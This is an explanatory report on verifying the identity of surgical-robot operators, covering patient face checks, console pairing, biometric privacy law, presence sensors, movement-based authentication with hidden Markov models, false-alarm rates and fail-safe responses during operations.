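The largest relevant study is from eye surgery, and its system also verified patients, not surgeons. Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system*, analysed 37,529 operations at Tsukazaki Hospital in Japan. Only 18,762 took place after the hospital introduced the system; the rest served as a comparison.

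Nursing staff photographed each patient beforehand. On the day of surgery, a nurse at the entrance to the operating room used a tablet to compare the patient's face with the photograph. Inside, the nurse used the same tablet to check that the team had prepared the correct eye and, for lens implants, the correct lens.

| Check | Average attempts | Average time | Failed because of poor images | Near misses found |
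|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's face | 1.13 | 11.8 seconds | 0.25% | 0 |
| Correct eye | 1.05 | 3.1 seconds | 0.24% | 4 |
| Correct lens | 1.15 | 8.6 seconds | 0.66% | 26 |

The system found 30 mistakes before they reached the patient, but none was a mistaken identity. Checking the faces of all 18,762 patients, at 11.8 seconds each, would take about 61 hours. The true rate of mix-ups could still be as high as about one in 6,250 operations, since, as a rule of thumb, no events in *n* cases is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/*n*.

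Tabuchi and colleagues also describe an earlier trial of a similar system at Tsukuba University Hospital, in which face recognition did less well. It recognised 92 per cent of 171 patients at the first attempt and 96.3 per cent after repeated attempts. A surgeon in a mask and cap would probably be harder to recognise than these patients, and there is less to gain from recognising a surgeon everyone in the room already knows.

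Five errors reached patients after the system was in place, compared with one reported before. The difference could be due to chance or to better detection. In four of the five cases, the team had not completed the relevant check. Two of these involved lenses the software could not yet recognise. In another, a doctor refused to do the time-out and injected the wrong eye.

The fifth case matters most for anyone planning to check surgeons. Staff had put the surgical drape over the wrong side, and four people missed it during the time out. The software kept flagging the mistake through eight attempts, but the nurse failed to get the warning across to the surgeon, who injected local anaesthetic into the wrong eye. The patient had no lasting harm. A nurse who finds it hard to tell a surgeon they have the wrong eye will not find it easier to tell them they have failed an identity check.

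### Pairing the console with the robot

When the console is in another city, nobody at the bedside can see which machine is controlling the robot. If the network lets one console connect to several robots, a correctly identified surgeon could also take control of instruments inside the wrong patient.

*Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures* (Wang, Buehler and colleagues, 2025) requires manufacturers to make sure that the correct console and robot are paired ("shall"). It permits them to use a session key to do this ("may"), but does not require it.

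The session key is a short code of letters or numbers used for one operation. The surgeon and the team beside the patient share it by voice, outside the data connection it protects. The console and the robot can begin communicating only after someone enters the correct code. If a technician selects the robot in operating room 3 by mistake, the code from room 5 will not open the connection.

The code should travel by a separate route, such as an ordinary telephone call. The guideline allows the audio link between the rooms to run over the same network as the robot's commands, and an intruder who controlled that network might be able to listen in.

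A correct code shows that two machines belong together and that someone at each end knew the code. It does not identify the surgeon, because anyone in the remote room could read it out. Software that recognised the surgeon's voice at the same moment would be using the one biometric that NIST rules out.

The conversation restores some of the informal recognition lost at a distance, particularly if the teams know each other. Video helps more. Wang and colleagues recommend that people in the patient's room have an adequate view of the remote surgeon, and they require that the surgeon's site have a view of the patient, the staff and the important monitors. A hospital that wants to be sure who is operating should require both views in its own rules, and have the bedside team look at the surgeon's face before anyone enters the code.

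The guideline also requires the network to authenticate all its users, but does not specify a method, biometric or otherwise. It leaves credentialing, licensing and liability to other guidelines. Most of its ten authors work for, or hold shares in, companies that make surgical robots or support remote surgery. These ties give them detailed knowledge of the machines and an interest in rules their products can meet.

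### Storing surgeons' biometrics

If a surgeon's fingerprint data is stolen, the hospital can't replace the fingerprints as it would a stolen badge. NIST recommends comparing biometrics on a local device where possible, because an attack on a central database could affect many people at once.

With a phone, the template can stay on the device, so the hospital need not hold it. But the hospital then has to trust the enrolment on that phone, and many phones accept more than one person's finger. NIST requires the user to present the biometric in a separate step from unlocking the phone, though the same fingerprint can be used for both. This prevents someone from logging in with a phone that its owner has left unlocked, but it does not stop someone whose finger the owner has enrolled.

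In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies. The regulation's definition of biometric data includes behavioural characteristics, so it could cover an operator signature. Explicit consent is one exception, but it is a weak basis for an employer because employees may not feel free to refuse. Offering a badge and PIN as a real alternative makes the consent more credible. Other exceptions, including those for employment duties and health care, depend on further conditions, often in national law. Member states can add their own limits on biometric data, so a hospital group may need different arrangements in different countries.

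Illinois's strict Biometric Information Privacy Act has led to multimillion-dollar settlements, according to Faegre Drinker (2023). It requires notice and consent, but it excludes information from patients in a health care setting and information "collected, used or stored for health care treatment, payment or operations" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Hospitals and their staff disagreed about whether the second exclusion covered workers as well as patients.

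In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital*, nurses sued over medicine cabinets that opened with a fingerprint. They alleged that their hospitals had not properly told them about collecting and storing their prints, Capitol News Illinois reported. They also sued BD, the company behind the scanning device, according to Justia. A robot manufacturer that stored surgeons' biometric templates could face similar claims.

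The Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the nurses on 30 November 2023. It held that the exclusion can apply to health workers' biometrics, in this case those used "to access medications and medical supplies for patient health care treatment", as quoted in Jackson Lewis' *Illinois BIPA's Healthcare Exemption Not Limited to Patient Information*. The ruling did not concern robots, but a fingerprint that unlocks a surgical robot for an operation seems at least as close to treatment as one that unlocks a medicine cabinet. The argument for excluding it would be much weaker if the hospital used the same fingerprint to record when surgeons arrived at work.

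## Checking the operator during the operation

A fingerprint at log-in shows who sat down at the console, but it becomes weaker evidence of who is at the controls as the operation goes on. Two kinds of check could continue after log-in. Presence sensors, which several robots on the market already have, detect whether somebody is in position to operate. Movement recognition would identify the operator from how they handle the controls, but the tests so far have used simulated and bench tasks.

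### Sensors that detect somebody

The da Vinci console has a head sensor. *da Vinci Head Sensor*, part of the documentation for dVRK, a research platform built from older da Vinci hardware, describes four flashing lights on one side of the viewer and four light detectors on the other. A head leaning into the viewer blocks the light. By default, the surgeon can't control the instruments unless the sensor detects a head, according to dVRK. This keeps the instruments still if the surgeon sits back to talk to an assistant, or if someone knocks a hand controller on an empty console. But the detectors only register blocked light, so anyone's head can trigger the sensor, even if their eyes are shut.

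Some newer robots have an open console, where the surgeon watches a screen instead of leaning into a viewer. On Medtronic's Hugo, the surgeon wears 3D glasses, and visitors can too. González Alfano, Moschovas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Implementation and outcomes of Hugo RAS System in robotic-assisted radical prostatectomy* that the surgeon's pair contains a security device that activates or locks the robot. The device distinguishes the surgeon's glasses from a visitor's but does not identify the person wearing them.

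The Senhance robot, from Asensus Surgical, operates only while the surgeon's left foot presses a pedal and three fingers of each hand touch sensors on the handles, according to *First Pediatric Pyeloplasty Using the Senhance Robotic System* (Holzer, Beyer and colleagues, 2022). Senhance also has an infrared eye tracker, but Holzer and colleagues describe it as a way to steer the camera, not as a check that the surgeon is watching.

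A patent application, *Interlock Mechanisms to Disengage and Engage a Teleoperation Mode* (2022), describes a system that combines several such signals. It would let the surgeon control the instruments only while looking at the display, with the controls and workspace ready for use. The system might check this with an eye tracker, a marker on the surgeon's glasses or mask, and a sensor in the chair. The aim is to prevent surgeons from accidentally moving an instrument when they look away while still holding the controllers.

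A related patent, *Surgeon disengagement detection during termination of teleoperation* (2023), describes software that detects when a surgeon has finished and is putting the controllers away. If the surgeon's head moves or grip loosens, the software checks whether the distance between the two hand controllers is changing in a way that does not look like surgery, for example because they are moving unusually fast. If so, it disconnects them from the instruments. Neither patent shows that any robot on sale works this way.

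None of these sensors identifies the operator, so none would detect that the trainee and the attending surgeon had swapped seats halfway through a gallbladder operation.

A presence sensor could still extend the identity check past log-in. At a closed console, one surgeon can't take over from another until the first lifts their head from the viewer. If the sensor has detected a head continuously since the fingerprint check, it is almost certainly the same person's. A manufacturer could therefore program the console to end the session and ask for the fingerprint again whenever the viewer is empty for more than a few seconds.

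Repeating the identity check whenever the surgeon's head leaves the console would catch most changes of seat using a sensor the console already has. It would also annoy surgeons, who have good reasons to lift their heads. A longer grace period would reduce the interruptions but give someone else time to take the seat. The check would not help if an attacker took over a remote link, because the real surgeon would still be at the console. The University of Washington group developed movement recognition largely with that attack in mind.

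### From grading surgeons to recognising them

Researchers first modelled surgeons' movements to measure skill. In earlier work that Bonaci and colleagues describe, researchers recorded ten surgeons removing gallbladders with keyhole instruments. They sorted the contacts between instrument and tissue into 14 types and built a statistical model of each surgeon at each step. Experts and novices differed in how much force they applied, which contacts they used and how long they spent on each.

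Bonaci and colleagues proposed in 2015 that similar data could tell individual surgeons apart. They compare the operator signature to handwriting. Many people may write a single letter the same way, but a long enough sample can identify the writer. A surgeon's sample might include the position, speed and angle of the controls, the force applied and the time between commands.

Comparing a surgeon's movements to handwriting overstates how reliably they identify the surgeon, because the movements also depend on the disease, the patient's condition, the robot and the network. Bonaci and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be impossible to separate these influences from the surgeon's own habits.

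In their outline, the software also learns the signature from data recorded at the start of the procedure. Without earlier recordings for comparison, it could detect a change of operator, but not that the wrong person had been operating from the beginning.

A doctoral dissertation from the same group, *Security of Teleoperated and Haptic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yan, 2018), combined a check at log-in with one that continues afterwards. The log-in check, a "haptic password", recognises people by how they sign their name or trace a pattern on a device that senses force. Yan concentrated on attacks through the network because access to the console and the robot would probably be closely monitored. This assumption is reasonable for outsiders, but it does not cover a colleague who is allowed in the room.

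Yan, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed account of the continuous check in *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*.

### How a hidden Markov model recognises a surgeon

A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through a series of states nobody can observe directly. Engineers have long used these models in speech recognition to infer words from sounds. Yan and colleagues treat a surgeon's gestures, such as positioning a needle or pulling a thread, as words and the whole task as a sentence. The software infers the gestures from measurements of movement alone.

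Each gesture has its own small model with several hidden states, which are roughly the stages of the gesture. Yan and colleagues got the best results with four. Two sets of probabilities define the model:

- The transition probabilities give the chance of staying in a stage, or moving to another, between one reading and the next.
- The emission probabilities give the chance of seeing a particular reading, such as a certain speed and angle, during each stage.

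To train the models, people first mark where each gesture begins and ends in recordings of a surgeon. The software adjusts the probabilities to fit that surgeon's recordings as closely as possible. It trains a separate model for each gesture by each surgeon, so seven people performing nine gestures need 63 models. A set of rules, which Yan and colleagues call a grammar, specifies which gesture can follow which.

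During the task, the software takes a short stretch of the latest movement, called a window. For each surgeon, it looks for the sequence of stages that best explains the readings. It does this one reading at a time, using the formula

ψ_j(t) = max_i [ψ_i(t − 1) + log a_ij] + log b_j(o_t)

Here ψ_j(t) is the score of the best sequence that ends in stage j at time t. The probability of moving from stage i to stage j is a_ij, and b_j(o_t) is how likely the new reading o_t would be if the surgeon were in stage j. The software considers each stage the surgeon could have just been in, keeps the best-scoring path to stage j, and adds a score for how well the new reading fits that stage. It uses logarithms so it can add scores instead of multiplying many small numbers.

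A sequence may run from one gesture into the next, but all the gestures must come from the same surgeon's models. The software picks the surgeon whose models give the highest score. It then moves the window forward by one reading and repeats the calculation.

### A worked example with two surgeons

Suppose a hospital has enrolled two surgeons, Ahmed and Baker, and the only gesture is pushing a needle through tissue. The gesture has two stages, reaching and pushing, and always starts with reaching. The console records only whether the hand is moving fast or slowly. If the surgeon is reaching at one reading, there is a 60 per cent chance that they are still reaching at the next and a 40 per cent chance that pushing has begun. Once pushing begins, it continues to the end of the window.

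The surgeons differ in their speed. Ahmed reaches quickly and pushes slowly, while Baker's speed changes less.

| Chance of each reading | Ahmed | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| Fast while reaching | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Slow while reaching | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fast while pushing | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Slow while pushing | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The first window contains three readings: fast, fast, slow. Under Ahmed's model, the most likely sequence is reach, reach, push, with a likelihood of 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.4 × 0.9), or 0.138. Under Baker's model, it is reach, push, push, with a likelihood of 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.4) × (1 × 0.6), or 0.048. The software picks Ahmed because his likelihood is almost three times Baker's.

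Later, a window contains slow, slow, fast. The best likelihood is now 0.012 for Ahmed and 0.048 for Baker. The software picks Baker, and if Ahmed logged in, it can raise an alarm.

Suppose a visitor produces fast, slow, fast. The best likelihoods are 0.046 for Ahmed and 0.048 for Baker. The software has to choose one of the two surgeons, so it picks Baker. To reject the visitor, it would need a rule for deciding that a movement fits neither surgeon well enough.

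### The virtual-reality test

Yan and colleagues first tried the method on ten people aged 18 to 28, most of whom had never used virtual reality or a force-feedback controller. Each participant wore a headset and used the controller to move a virtual ring over a series of pegs, in a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. The controller pushed back if the ring came too close to a peg or the board, and guided the hand towards the next peg.

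The participants practised 10 to 15 times and then did the task five times while the computer took 60 readings a second of the ring's velocity, its angle and the force applied. The researchers divided the task into three gestures: carrying the ring to the next peg, putting it on and pulling it off. They trained the software on all but one of a participant's attempts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every attempt.

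The software picked the right person 70 per cent of the time with a one-second window and almost 80 per cent with a five-second window, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy varied a lot between people. In the one-second test, the software recognised one participant in 94 per cent of windows and another in only 47 per cent.

Yan and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the best accuracy on these same recordings, which probably makes the results look slightly too good. The number of test windows is also misleading, because the tens of thousands of windows came from only 50 attempts at the task, and each window shares all but one of its readings with the window before it.

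### The test on da Vinci recordings

The second test used JIGSAWS, a public set of recordings from Johns Hopkins University in which eight people with different amounts of experience practised suturing, needle passing and knot tying on a da Vinci robot. The robot recorded their movements 30 times a second, and the recordings come with hand-labelled gestures.

Yan and colleagues included only people with five complete recordings of a task, which left seven people for suturing, five for knot tying and two for needle passing. The table gives the share of windows in which the software identified the right person.

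| Task | People tested | Random guessing | 5-second window | 3-second window | 1-second window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual ring | 10 | 10% | 79.78% | 79.63% | 70.12% |
| Suturing | 7 | 14% | 94.79% | 94.29% | 92.78% |
| Needle passing | 2 | 50% | 91.36% | 91.95% | 91.75% |
| Knot tying | 5 | 20% | 85.00% | 84.11% | 81.13% |

The software identified the operator with more than 80 per cent accuracy on all three da Vinci tasks, even from one second of movement. The suturing result is the most impressive because the software had to choose among seven people. Accuracy was almost as high for needle passing, but the software only had to tell two people apart.

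The averages also hide some persistent mistakes. In knot tying with a one-second window, the software mistook participant F for participant G in 36 per cent of F's windows. If F had taken over from G, the check would have missed the change more than a third of the time. A five-second window did not help, as the software made the same mistake in 39 per cent of F's windows. F and G may tie knots in similar ways.

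The software also made mistakes during suturing, picking the wrong person in about 19 per cent of participant B's one-second windows. A system that sounded an alarm after every such mistake would be unusable in a long operation.

Yan and colleagues also simulated an impostor by joining the first half of one participant's recording to the second half of another's. They measured how long the second person's score took to overtake the first's.

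| Task | 5-second window | 3-second window | 1-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual ring | 2.35 seconds | 1.51 seconds | 0.49 seconds |
| Suturing | 2.99 seconds | 1.73 seconds | 0.53 seconds |
| Needle passing | 2.55 seconds | 1.56 seconds | 0.62 seconds |
| Knot tying | 2.35 seconds | 1.26 seconds | 0.42 seconds |

A short window responds to a change of operator sooner because the new operator's movements fill it sooner, but its scores are less stable. The table shows how long the scores take to cross, and a hospital would probably want the change to last for a while before anyone acted on it.

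### Strangers, colleagues and copied movements

The software already had a model of everyone in these tests, including the simulated impostors. The results therefore don't include a false match rate for strangers, which a hospital would need most if it wanted to keep outsiders off a remote console.

The method could in principle reject strangers. Yan and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model needs training data only from the genuine operator, so nobody has to collect examples from impostors. A hospital could set a minimum score and reject any movement that scored below it. But the published accuracy figures come from choosing the best match in a small group, so they do not show how well such a minimum would work.

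Yan and colleagues expect a real attacker to be easier to detect than their simulated one, because harmful movements should differ more from the surgeon's usual ones. This makes sense for an attacker who starts tearing tissue, but not for a colleague who quietly takes over and does the operation properly, which is closer to what David Antoon alleged in Cleveland.

An attacker could also record a surgeon's real commands and play them back. The movements would match because they came from the right person. Yan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, looking for sequences almost identical to earlier ones, since people never repeat a movement exactly.

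To handle planned changes of operator, Yan and colleagues suggest a list of approved operators, so that the check accepts a movement if it matches any of them. In a teaching operation, this would prevent an alarm each time the attending and the trainee exchanged control. But it would also accept the trainee during a step that the attending was supposed to do. Catching that would require a record of who should be operating at each step, which somebody would have to enter and keep up to date.

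The tasks were simple and followed a fixed pattern. Yan and colleagues expect that less structured work will need better ways to divide movement into gestures and better rules for the order in which gestures can occur. Real operations include bleeding, scar tissue and changes of plan, and a surgeon who responds to them well may move in ways that are missing from the training data.

### A surgeon's movements change

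In the virtual-reality study, each participant's data came from a single day. Even within that day, Yan and colleagues noticed some people improving and others losing patience towards the end. The researchers warn that fatigue, time pressure and growing skill could change a surgeon's signature.

Evidence from real operations supports the warning about growing skill. Liu, Shields and colleagues (2025) followed one surgeon through 33 robotic gallbladder removals between October 2020 and January 2022 in *Early learning curve changes in objective performance indicators during robotic cholecystectomy*. The surgeon had already done more than 1,000 of these operations with hand-held keyhole instruments, but only six with the robot.

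Over the 33 operations, the robot's arms spent less time moving while the surgeon clipped and cut the cystic duct. The surgeon also used the clutch more often when dealing with the artery, and moved the camera faster. Some of these changes may have been due to chance, because Liu and colleagues compared hundreds of measurements, or to some of the later patients being harder to operate on. Still, a signature recorded at the start would probably have been a poor match by the end.

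Surgeons change at different rates. Ueki, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery*, studied prostate removals with the Hinotori, a Japanese robot, and compared two experts who were adapting to it. Over 18 operations, one came to use about half as much space with the left hand and to join the bladder to the urethra about 26 per cent faster. The other's performance stayed much the same from the first operation.

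Yan and colleagues would remedy this by updating the signature after each verified operation. The verification would have to rely on something other than the signature, such as a fingerprint and the team's record of who operated. Otherwise, if a substitute got past the check once, the software could add the substitute's movements to the surgeon's signature and accept them more readily next time.

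### Recognising the person or their experience

Movement also reveals how experienced a surgeon is. In November 2026, Ballo, Billato and colleagues published a study of 234 robotic gallbladder dissections in the *Annals of Surgery*. Software using only movement data scored 0.97 out of 1 at distinguishing attending surgeons from trainees, according to STITCHES's *Robot motion data predicts surgeon experience* (2026).

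The software might notice the difference in experience when an attending and a trainee swap seats, even without knowing who either person is. It would not help if one attending replaced another with similar experience.

The software's success on the JIGSAWS recordings may have come partly from recognising levels of skill, because the people recorded ranged from novices with less than 10 hours of robotic experience to experts with more than 100. Telling apart seven equally experienced surgeons from one department would be a harder test, and closer to what the software would have to do in a hospital.

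Yan and colleagues suggest that experts should be easier to recognise, because practice gives them a settled way of working. Their figures support this only weakly. The software recognised experts in about 94 per cent of their five-second windows and everyone else in 90 per cent, but with one-second windows both figures were about 89 per cent.

Ueki and colleagues found better evidence for individual habits while trying to measure skill. They analysed 98 real operations by 16 surgeons and trained software to distinguish certified proctors, who are qualified to teach the procedure, from other surgeons. They scored the software by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen proctor's operation above a randomly chosen non-proctor's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

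Using all 25 movement measurements, the software scored 0.888 when its training data could include other operations by the same surgeons. When Ueki and colleagues tested it on surgeons who were not in its training data, the score fell to 0.571. They concluded that the software had partly learned the habits of particular surgeons instead of general signs of expertise.

This flaw in measuring skill is encouraging for operator signatures, because it suggests that surgeons' individual patterns persist even though real patients vary. But Ueki and colleagues did not test whether the software could identify the surgeon, and a model can learn enough about individual surgeons to distort a skill score without being accurate enough for an identity check.

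One simple measurement, the number of peaks in the left hand's speed, held up much better. It separated proctors from non-proctors with a score of 0.869, even for unfamiliar surgeons. A hospital might therefore need only a few measurements to detect an inexperienced operator, but would probably need many more to recognise a particular surgeon.

### Signatures from video, and a privacy problem

Research on surgeons' movements still relies heavily on JIGSAWS. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026) uses the dataset to grade skill and notes that it has a limited number of videos per task.

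Zhan and Moore (2025), in *Agentic Surgical AI*, used the same recordings to model what they call surgeons' style fingerprints. Their software predicts a surgeon's gestures from the video, the task and a description of the surgeon. In the most detailed version, the description contains the surgeon's identity number and average skill score, and the software's first choice was right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent with a simpler representation of identity.

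The software receives the surgeon's identity as an input, so this is not a test of authentication. Zhan and Moore's main contribution here is a warning about privacy. They trained a second program to tell the stored descriptions of real surgeons from artificial ones, and it did so almost perfectly with the most detailed descriptions. The experiment involved few surgeons, and recognizing a real description is easier than identifying the surgeon in an anonymous recording. But it shows that a model of a surgeon's style can leak information about whose data went into it.

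Data on instrument movement may also become easier to obtain. Turkcan, Samal and Kostic (2026), in *Surgical Kinematics from Monocular Video with Learned Articulated Motion Constraints*, reconstructed the position, angle and jaw opening of robotic instruments from ordinary single-camera video. Across 2,802 recordings, their estimates of the distance an instrument travelled were off by an average of 0.34 centimetres, compared with 0.45 for an earlier method.

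If that is accurate enough to recognise a surgeon, a hospital could check the operator without access to the robot's internal data. Anyone with a library of surgical videos could also try to identify the surgeons in it. Turkcan and colleagues tested neither use, and the error might hide the small differences between surgeons. Still, a hospital that removes names from its videos should not assume that the surgeons are anonymous.

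### The case for movement recognition

The best argument for movement recognition is that surgeons would not have to do anything extra. *Continuous Authentication of Users to Robotic Technologies Using Behavioural Biometrics* (Almohamade, 2022) makes this argument for factories. For the thesis, Almohamade tested continuous checks on people who guided a robot by hand, wore a sensor glove or controlled a robot remotely, using data from their normal work. A surgeon at a console has even more reason to value this, because scanning a finger would mean letting go of the controls during an operation.

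The check can also run at the robot's end of a remote link. Yan and colleagues designed it to analyse the commands the robot receives, which may differ from those the surgeon sent. It could therefore detect an attacker who took over after the surgeon passed a fingerprint check, while the surgeon was still at the console.

Securing the link is still the main defence against hijacking. Yan and colleagues worry that encryption could delay the surgeon's commands, but Yan's dissertation reports that in the group's earlier experiments on the Raven II, some existing cryptographic methods looked able to counter hijacking without slowing the system.

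Although the check needs no extra device, somebody has to record each surgeon several times, label the gestures unless software can do so reliably, and repeat the work for other procedures. The hospital also needs the movement data. Liu and colleagues used Intuitive's own data recorder, and the company's annotators divided the operations into steps. Ueki and colleagues note that each manufacturer stores its data in its own way, which makes it difficult to use one method across different robots. A buyer interested in operator signatures should therefore ask whether the hospital can get the robot's movement data during an operation, and in what format.

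For a console in the operating room, a fingerprint at log-in and a head sensor that ends the session when the surgeon leaves would be simpler and easier to trust than movement recognition. Movement recognition could be more useful for remote surgery, but it isn't ready to be used to decide who may operate. A hospital could first run it without letting it stop the robot, and compare its results with what the team knows about who was at the controls.

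A convincing trial would follow surgeons with similar experience through real operations over many months. It would leave some surgeons out of the training data to test how the system handles strangers, and would include tired surgeons, difficult patients and planned handovers. The researchers should report each surgeon's false match and false non-match rates as well as the averages, because a hospital that employs someone like participant F would need the individual rates.

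## Setting the threshold and deciding what a failed check does

Before a hospital can use movement recognition, someone has to choose the score below which the check fails. *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement* (2023) tested a similar check on people using a computer mouse and plotted the false match and false non-match rates at 21 thresholds as a curve. A hospital could ask a robot's supplier for a similar curve for each surgeon.

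The curve is not enough to choose a threshold, because a check that runs throughout an operation has thousands of chances to be wrong.

### False alarms in a three-hour operation

A system that checks the operator once a second makes 10,800 checks in a three-hour operation. At an illustrative false non-match rate of 1 per cent, the authorised surgeon would set off about 108 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds.

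One remedy is to sound the alarm only after three failures in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that a given three consecutive checks all fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That gives roughly one false alarm in every 90 operations.

But errors in successive checks are not independent. If a check runs every second and uses the last five seconds of movement, two neighbouring checks share four seconds of data, and three in a row share three. One awkward movement can therefore cause all three to fail. Spacing the checks further apart would remove the overlap, but not the effects of fatigue or time pressure, which may last much longer than a few seconds.

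Suppose that after one failure, the next check fails 90 per cent of the time. The overall failure rate is still 1 per cent, but the 108 failures now come in about 11 runs, averaging ten checks each. About 81 per cent of those runs last at least three checks, so the surgeon gets about nine false alarms per operation instead of one every 90 operations. A buyer should therefore ask how many false alarms the system raised per complete operation, as well as its false non-match rate.

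Errors also cluster in particular people, as they did in the virtual-reality test by Yan and colleagues. *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication* (2017) found that such systematic errors were very common across 16 biometric datasets. It recommends reporting the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to show whether a few people account for most of the errors.

Clustering also affects how well the checks catch substitutes. If each check independently catches a substitute 80 per cent of the time, the substitute will fail three in a row after about five seconds on average. But if the substitute moves like the surgeon, the software may keep accepting them however often it checks.

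Published error rates may also be too low. Of 25 papers examined in *Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, 13 either trained the software on data from impostors or picked training samples at random from the whole dataset. On real data, training on impostors understated error rates by 63 per cent and random sampling by 81 per cent. The larger understatement would make a true error rate of 5 per cent look like about 1 per cent. Yan and colleagues avoided random sampling, but their software already had a model of every simulated impostor.

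Accuracy at picking the best match from a small group also cannot be used as a false non-match rate. The 93 per cent accuracy for suturing with one-second windows does not mean the software would reject the right surgeon 7 per cent of the time.

### How many alarms are real

Even one false alarm in 100 operations is a lot if substitution is rare. Suppose the wrong person takes the controls in 1 of every 100,000 operations, and the check catches 99 per cent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other operations. These figures are also illustrative, and the true rate of substitution in robotic surgery is unknown.

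In 100,000 operations, the check would probably catch the one wrong operator, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 1,000 others. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. The table shows how this share changes with the false-alarm rate and the frequency of wrong operators, if the check still catches 99 per cent of them.

| Wrong person at the controls | False alarms in 1% of operations | False alarms in 0.1% | False alarms in 0.01% |
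|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 operations | 1 alarm in 1,000 is real | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 operations | 1 in 100 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 operations | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 | 10 in 11 |

Catching every wrong operator instead of 99 per cent would barely change these figures. Reducing false alarms matters much more. The 1 per cent in the first column is optimistic, since the three-in-a-row rule achieves roughly that rate when errors are independent. With the clustered errors in the earlier example, nearly every operation would have a false alarm.

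Staff who see hundreds of false alarms and no real ones will reasonably start to ignore them. The first response to a failed check therefore has to do little harm when the alarm is false.

### Five responses, with an artery in the jaws

Suppose the artery to the gallbladder starts to bleed during a robotic operation. The surgeon is holding it closed in the jaws of one instrument when the identity check fails.

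The system can **log a failed check silently**. Nothing changes for the patient, and the surgeon can go on to clip the artery. A substitute could also continue, so a silent log is suitable for testing a new check or investigating afterwards, but not for preventing an unauthorized person from operating.

A failed check can alert the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, while the surgeon keeps control of the instruments. If the console is in the same room, the nurse can look at who is sitting there. In a remote operation, the nurse can look at the video link and ask whether the surgeon is making the movements on the screen. The alert should not appear in the surgeon's viewer while an artery is bleeding.

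The system could respond to a failed check by asking for a fingerprint as a second check. This would clear up most false alarms, because a surgeon's fingerprint stays the same even when their movements are unusual. A reader that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine prints would leave about 50 of the 1,000 false alarms in the example. Allowing a second attempt would leave two or three if the attempts were independent, and more than one in four of the remaining alarms would then be real. But the surgeon has to let go of a hand controller to scan a finger, and can't adjust the instrument it controls if the artery starts to slip, so the request should wait until the bleeding is under control.

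A failed check could **pause the instruments**. The nearest existing example is the emergency stop. In a draft manual for the da Vinci Si, an older model, Intuitive Surgical (2014) explains that the stop leaves the instruments and camera in their last commanded position. Closed jaws stay closed, but their grip may weaken, so an artery held in them could slip out while the surgeon can do nothing. Staff can restore control by pressing "Recover" on a touchscreen. A manufacturer could design a gentler pause for identity checks, but would have to show that it kept the full grip.

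**Locking the console** has the same immediate effect as a pause but lasts until someone unlocks it. If an authorised surgeon is ready at a second console, the system could transfer control there. Otherwise, the bedside team has to control the bleeding another way, and may have to remove the robot and open the patient.

Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) asked an international panel how to remove a robot in an emergency (*Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*). All 40 people who voted on the question agreed that the arm controlling the bleeding should stay in place until the team can control it another way, either with a hand-held keyhole instrument or through an open incision. The recommendations are expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested the full set in use.

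The panel also agreed, by 41 votes to 1, that in the most urgent cases the bedside team should not start removing instruments without an explicit instruction from the console surgeon. That rule is hard to follow if the alarm is about whether the person at the console is the surgeon. A hospital that locks consoles would need to name someone else who can give the instruction.

Removing the robot also takes time. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 simulated cardiac arrests with experienced staff at one German hospital. Detaching the robot took an average of 21 seconds with a da Vinci Xi and 41 seconds with a Hugo. The average time from the start of the emergency to the first chest compression fell from 58 seconds in the first round of training to 32 in the third, but one inexperienced team took 106 seconds. The dummy did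 not bleed, so a team that first had to secure an artery would probably take longer.

### What it means to fail safely

A failed identity check can lock the console before the operation, when the lock only causes delay. Once instruments are inside the patient, the console should stay usable even if the check fails, because locking out the right surgeon can cause the injury that the check was supposed to prevent.

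ISAGCA's *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems* similarly distinguishes office computer security, which traditionally puts confidentiality first, from security for machinery, which puts safety first. Engineers have also applied the standards it summarizes to medical devices.

The robot's arms also need a safe way to stop. *State of the Art and Future Opportunities in MRI-Guided Robot-Assisted Surgery* describes how robots that detect an inconsistency in their own readings commonly either freeze or let the arm go limp. In the bleeding example, a limp arm could pull on the artery or release it, while a frozen arm would stay put but might be in the way of someone trying to help. Some robots can lock the arm in position while still allowing someone to withdraw the instrument by hand.

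A machine can be in a safe state while the patient needs urgent help. A safety notice from Intuitive Surgical describes a joint-sensor fault that "leaves the system in a safe state". If the fault persists, the surgeon still has to decide whether to continue with three arms, abandon the operation or switch to another method.

For remote surgery, the consensus guideline by Wang and colleagues sets two requirements for security controls:

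- Manufacturers must evaluate the controls to make sure they do not cause uncontrolled or undesired changes in the robot's behaviour. Examples include extra delay and, at worst, unexpected movement.
- If a security control fails, fail-safe features must prevent the failure from causing undesirable behaviour or disrupting an ongoing procedure.

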